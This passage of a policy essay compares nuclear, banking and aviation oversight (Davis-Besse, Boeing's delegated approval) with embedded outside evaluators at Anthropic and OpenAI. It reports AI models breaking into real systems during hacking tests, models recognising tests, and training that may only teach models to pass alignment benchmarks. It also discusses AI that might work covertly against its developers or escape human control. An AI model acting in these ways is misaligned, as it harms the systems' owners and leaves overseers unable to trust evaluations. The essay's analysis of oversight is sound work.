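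In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from a leak had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The plant's performance indicators had all been green. One of them measured coolant leakage, which had stayed well below the permitted limit. The leak was dangerous because of where the acid collected, which the indicator didn't record.

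For years there had been other signs, with rust and boric acid clogging filters and coating equipment inside the reactor building. Inspectors knew about some of this but didn't realise what it meant. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. The owner later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the commission.

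Davis-Besse is therefore as much a problem for defenders of judgment as for defenders of indicators. The green ratings probably made it harder for inspectors to take the other signs seriously, because the plant looked healthy. In 2006 the commission changed the process so that inspectors would look for patterns of weak safety culture in their findings, but it created no separate indicator for safety culture.

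An executive order of May 2025 told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. It also set an 18-month deadline for licensing decisions on new reactors. The multitask model applies to regulators as well as companies. The time a licence takes is much easier to measure than the care staff take in reviewing the application, so a hard deadline may lead them to review it less carefully.

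### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Boeing has a unit of its own employees who approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

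The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who had to judge it never got a full account of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

A congressional investigation found that some of Boeing's delegates had known of safety concerns that didn't reach the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The delegates had expertise and excellent access, but their careers depended on Boeing. A December 2020 law gave the FAA power to approve who serves as a delegate and required manufacturers to tell the agency more about critical systems.

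The FAA has since used indicators and inspections together. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't refitted four bolts. The FAA barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the aircraft a month. It also tracked six indicators of factory quality, including rework hours, parts shortages and employee proficiency. In October 2025 it raised the limit to 42 after its own inspectors reviewed the production lines.

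Good indicators alone didn't entitle Boeing to build faster, because it also had to satisfy inspectors. The limit also held back production, which competed with careful work. A cap on training would do much the same for an AI developer. Boeing could still improve some indicators on paper, for instance by recording less rework, but to build faster it would also have had to fool inspectors who walk through the factory.

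The FAA still delegates some safety certification to Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The same month it proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off an aircraft the delegate had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

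### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI arrangements of late 2026 are voluntary. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help rivals or malicious users, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work there, using company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require some redactions.

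METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was removed, so readers at least know how much of the case they have to take on trust.

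OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems work covertly against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information.

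Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, which has influence over the company, will see those results in the full report. But a regulator worried about internal models would learn nothing about them from the public version.

Another restriction particularly affects unmeasured safety work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Outsiders learn about a company's security culture mainly by talking to people, so evidence about it will be the hardest to publish. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level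 access Sam Altman promised in September.

Preparing evidence for an outside supervisor can improve a company's own monitoring, even before the supervisor reads any of it. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is a single case, but it suggests that outside supervision and internal monitoring are complements.

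### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review that METR wrote without employee-like access is the best example so far of judgment adding something that a score lacks. Anthropic published two long reports in 2026 on the risks from its models. The August report raised the rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

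The rating depends on a chain of eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's alignment tests support only one of the four arguments for the claim about misalignment. The other three draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the way the company trained the current models. A regulator who looked only at alignment scores would see a small part of the case.

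Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the whole argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After they saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, its monitoring seemed weaker to them than it had from the public evidence.

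The reviewers and the company thus agreed on the rating but not on the reasons for it. A single score can't show those reasons, which determine how long the rating will hold. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low as models improve, but if the risk is low only because the models are too weak to do much harm, it will rise as they get stronger.

The review has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Part of the difficulty is that a model can recognise some tests, and the main disagreement in an earlier review by METR (2026) was over how sensitive this left Anthropic's alignment assessment.

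A second review, of the risks from automated AI research, shows how little information a threshold can give. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the company had plausibly exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A rule that took effect at 2 would treat 1.97 as safe, though nobody can measure research speed that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

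### Powers, pay and publication

| Reviewers | Who chooses and pays them | What they or their agency can do after a bad finding | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Public agencies, funded by bank fees or the Federal Reserve's own income | Order changes, fine the bank or restrict its growth | Formal orders, but no ratings |
| Nuclear inspectors | A public agency, funded mostly by fees from licence holders | Inspect more, fine the owner or shut the plant | Most inspection reports, and the colours |
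| Boeing's delegates | Boeing, with FAA approval of members | Refuse approval; the FAA can limit production or ground aircraft | Little of the evidence |
| METR at Anthropic | Invited by Anthropic; funded by donors | Publish | Conclusions, with some evidence redacted |
| OpenAI's assessors | Invited by OpenAI; Transluce takes no payment | Publish; Transluce can also go to a board committee | Reports, with redactions |

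METR can say far more in public than a bank examiner can, but it can't make Anthropic do anything, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Publicity sometimes works, as when METR found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then reviewed the changes Anthropic planned to make. But the Belfer Center found that companies seldom respond publicly to outside evaluations, which suggests that such cases are uncommon. Apollo Research similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its own line of work, embedded evaluation, may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

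Who pays the reviewer seems to matter less than whether the company under review can choose it. Banks and nuclear plants pay for much of their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory and they can't easily replace a strict supervisor. METR takes no money from frontier developers and raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs developers to give it access.

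Friendship between evaluators and developers' staff is harder to deal with. METR's personal ties to developers have already drawn criticism, and Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The nuclear commission can move an inspector to one of dozens of other plants, but an AI evaluator has only a handful of leading developers to move between.

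Expertise is scarce too. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that standard, six people can't cover a leading AI company, just as 45 FAA staff couldn't check the work of 1,500 Boeing delegates. An AI regulator might respond as the FAA did, by letting the company's own experts do most of the judging. If so, the regulator should at least appoint those experts itself and protect their careers.

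### Where the precedents mislead

Bank examiners can learn from a record of past failures, but AI supervisors have no comparable record. Nuclear engineers can estimate a small increase in the chance of core damage because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can say whether a flaw in an AI company's monitoring raises the yearly risk of catastrophe by one in a million or one in a hundred. Coloured bands for AI findings would therefore be guesses, even if they looked precise.

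Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra concludes that researchers can't develop safety standards if they must rely on other people's private judgment.

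Banking's secret ratings are a poor model for AI. Secrecy does less damage in banking because banks also publish accounts under common standards, and outsiders can learn from each failure. An AI evaluator's report may be one of the few sources from which other researchers can learn how to evaluate models, so redactions both weaken the report and slow the development of better tests. Some secrecy is unavoidable, especially about the security of models' weights, but the case for publishing methods and negative findings is stronger in AI than in banking.

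AI also changes too fast for some of these procedures. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed about 16 months after the findings on its liquidity, and it was still much the same kind of business. An AI developer could replace its main model several times in that period. Quarterly indicators stay meaningful for a reactor because it changes so little from year to year, but Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had stopped distinguishing between strong models by August 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tries to address this by assessing whole companies, including their most capable internal models, at regular intervals instead of waiting for each release.

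Aviation may be the closest of the three to AI development. The United States has one large maker of airliners, and the regulator needs the company's knowledge and can't easily let it fail. But after two crashes of the 737 MAX, officials could ground the plane and study what had gone wrong. With the most dangerous AI systems, a supervisor may have to act before there is any accident to study.
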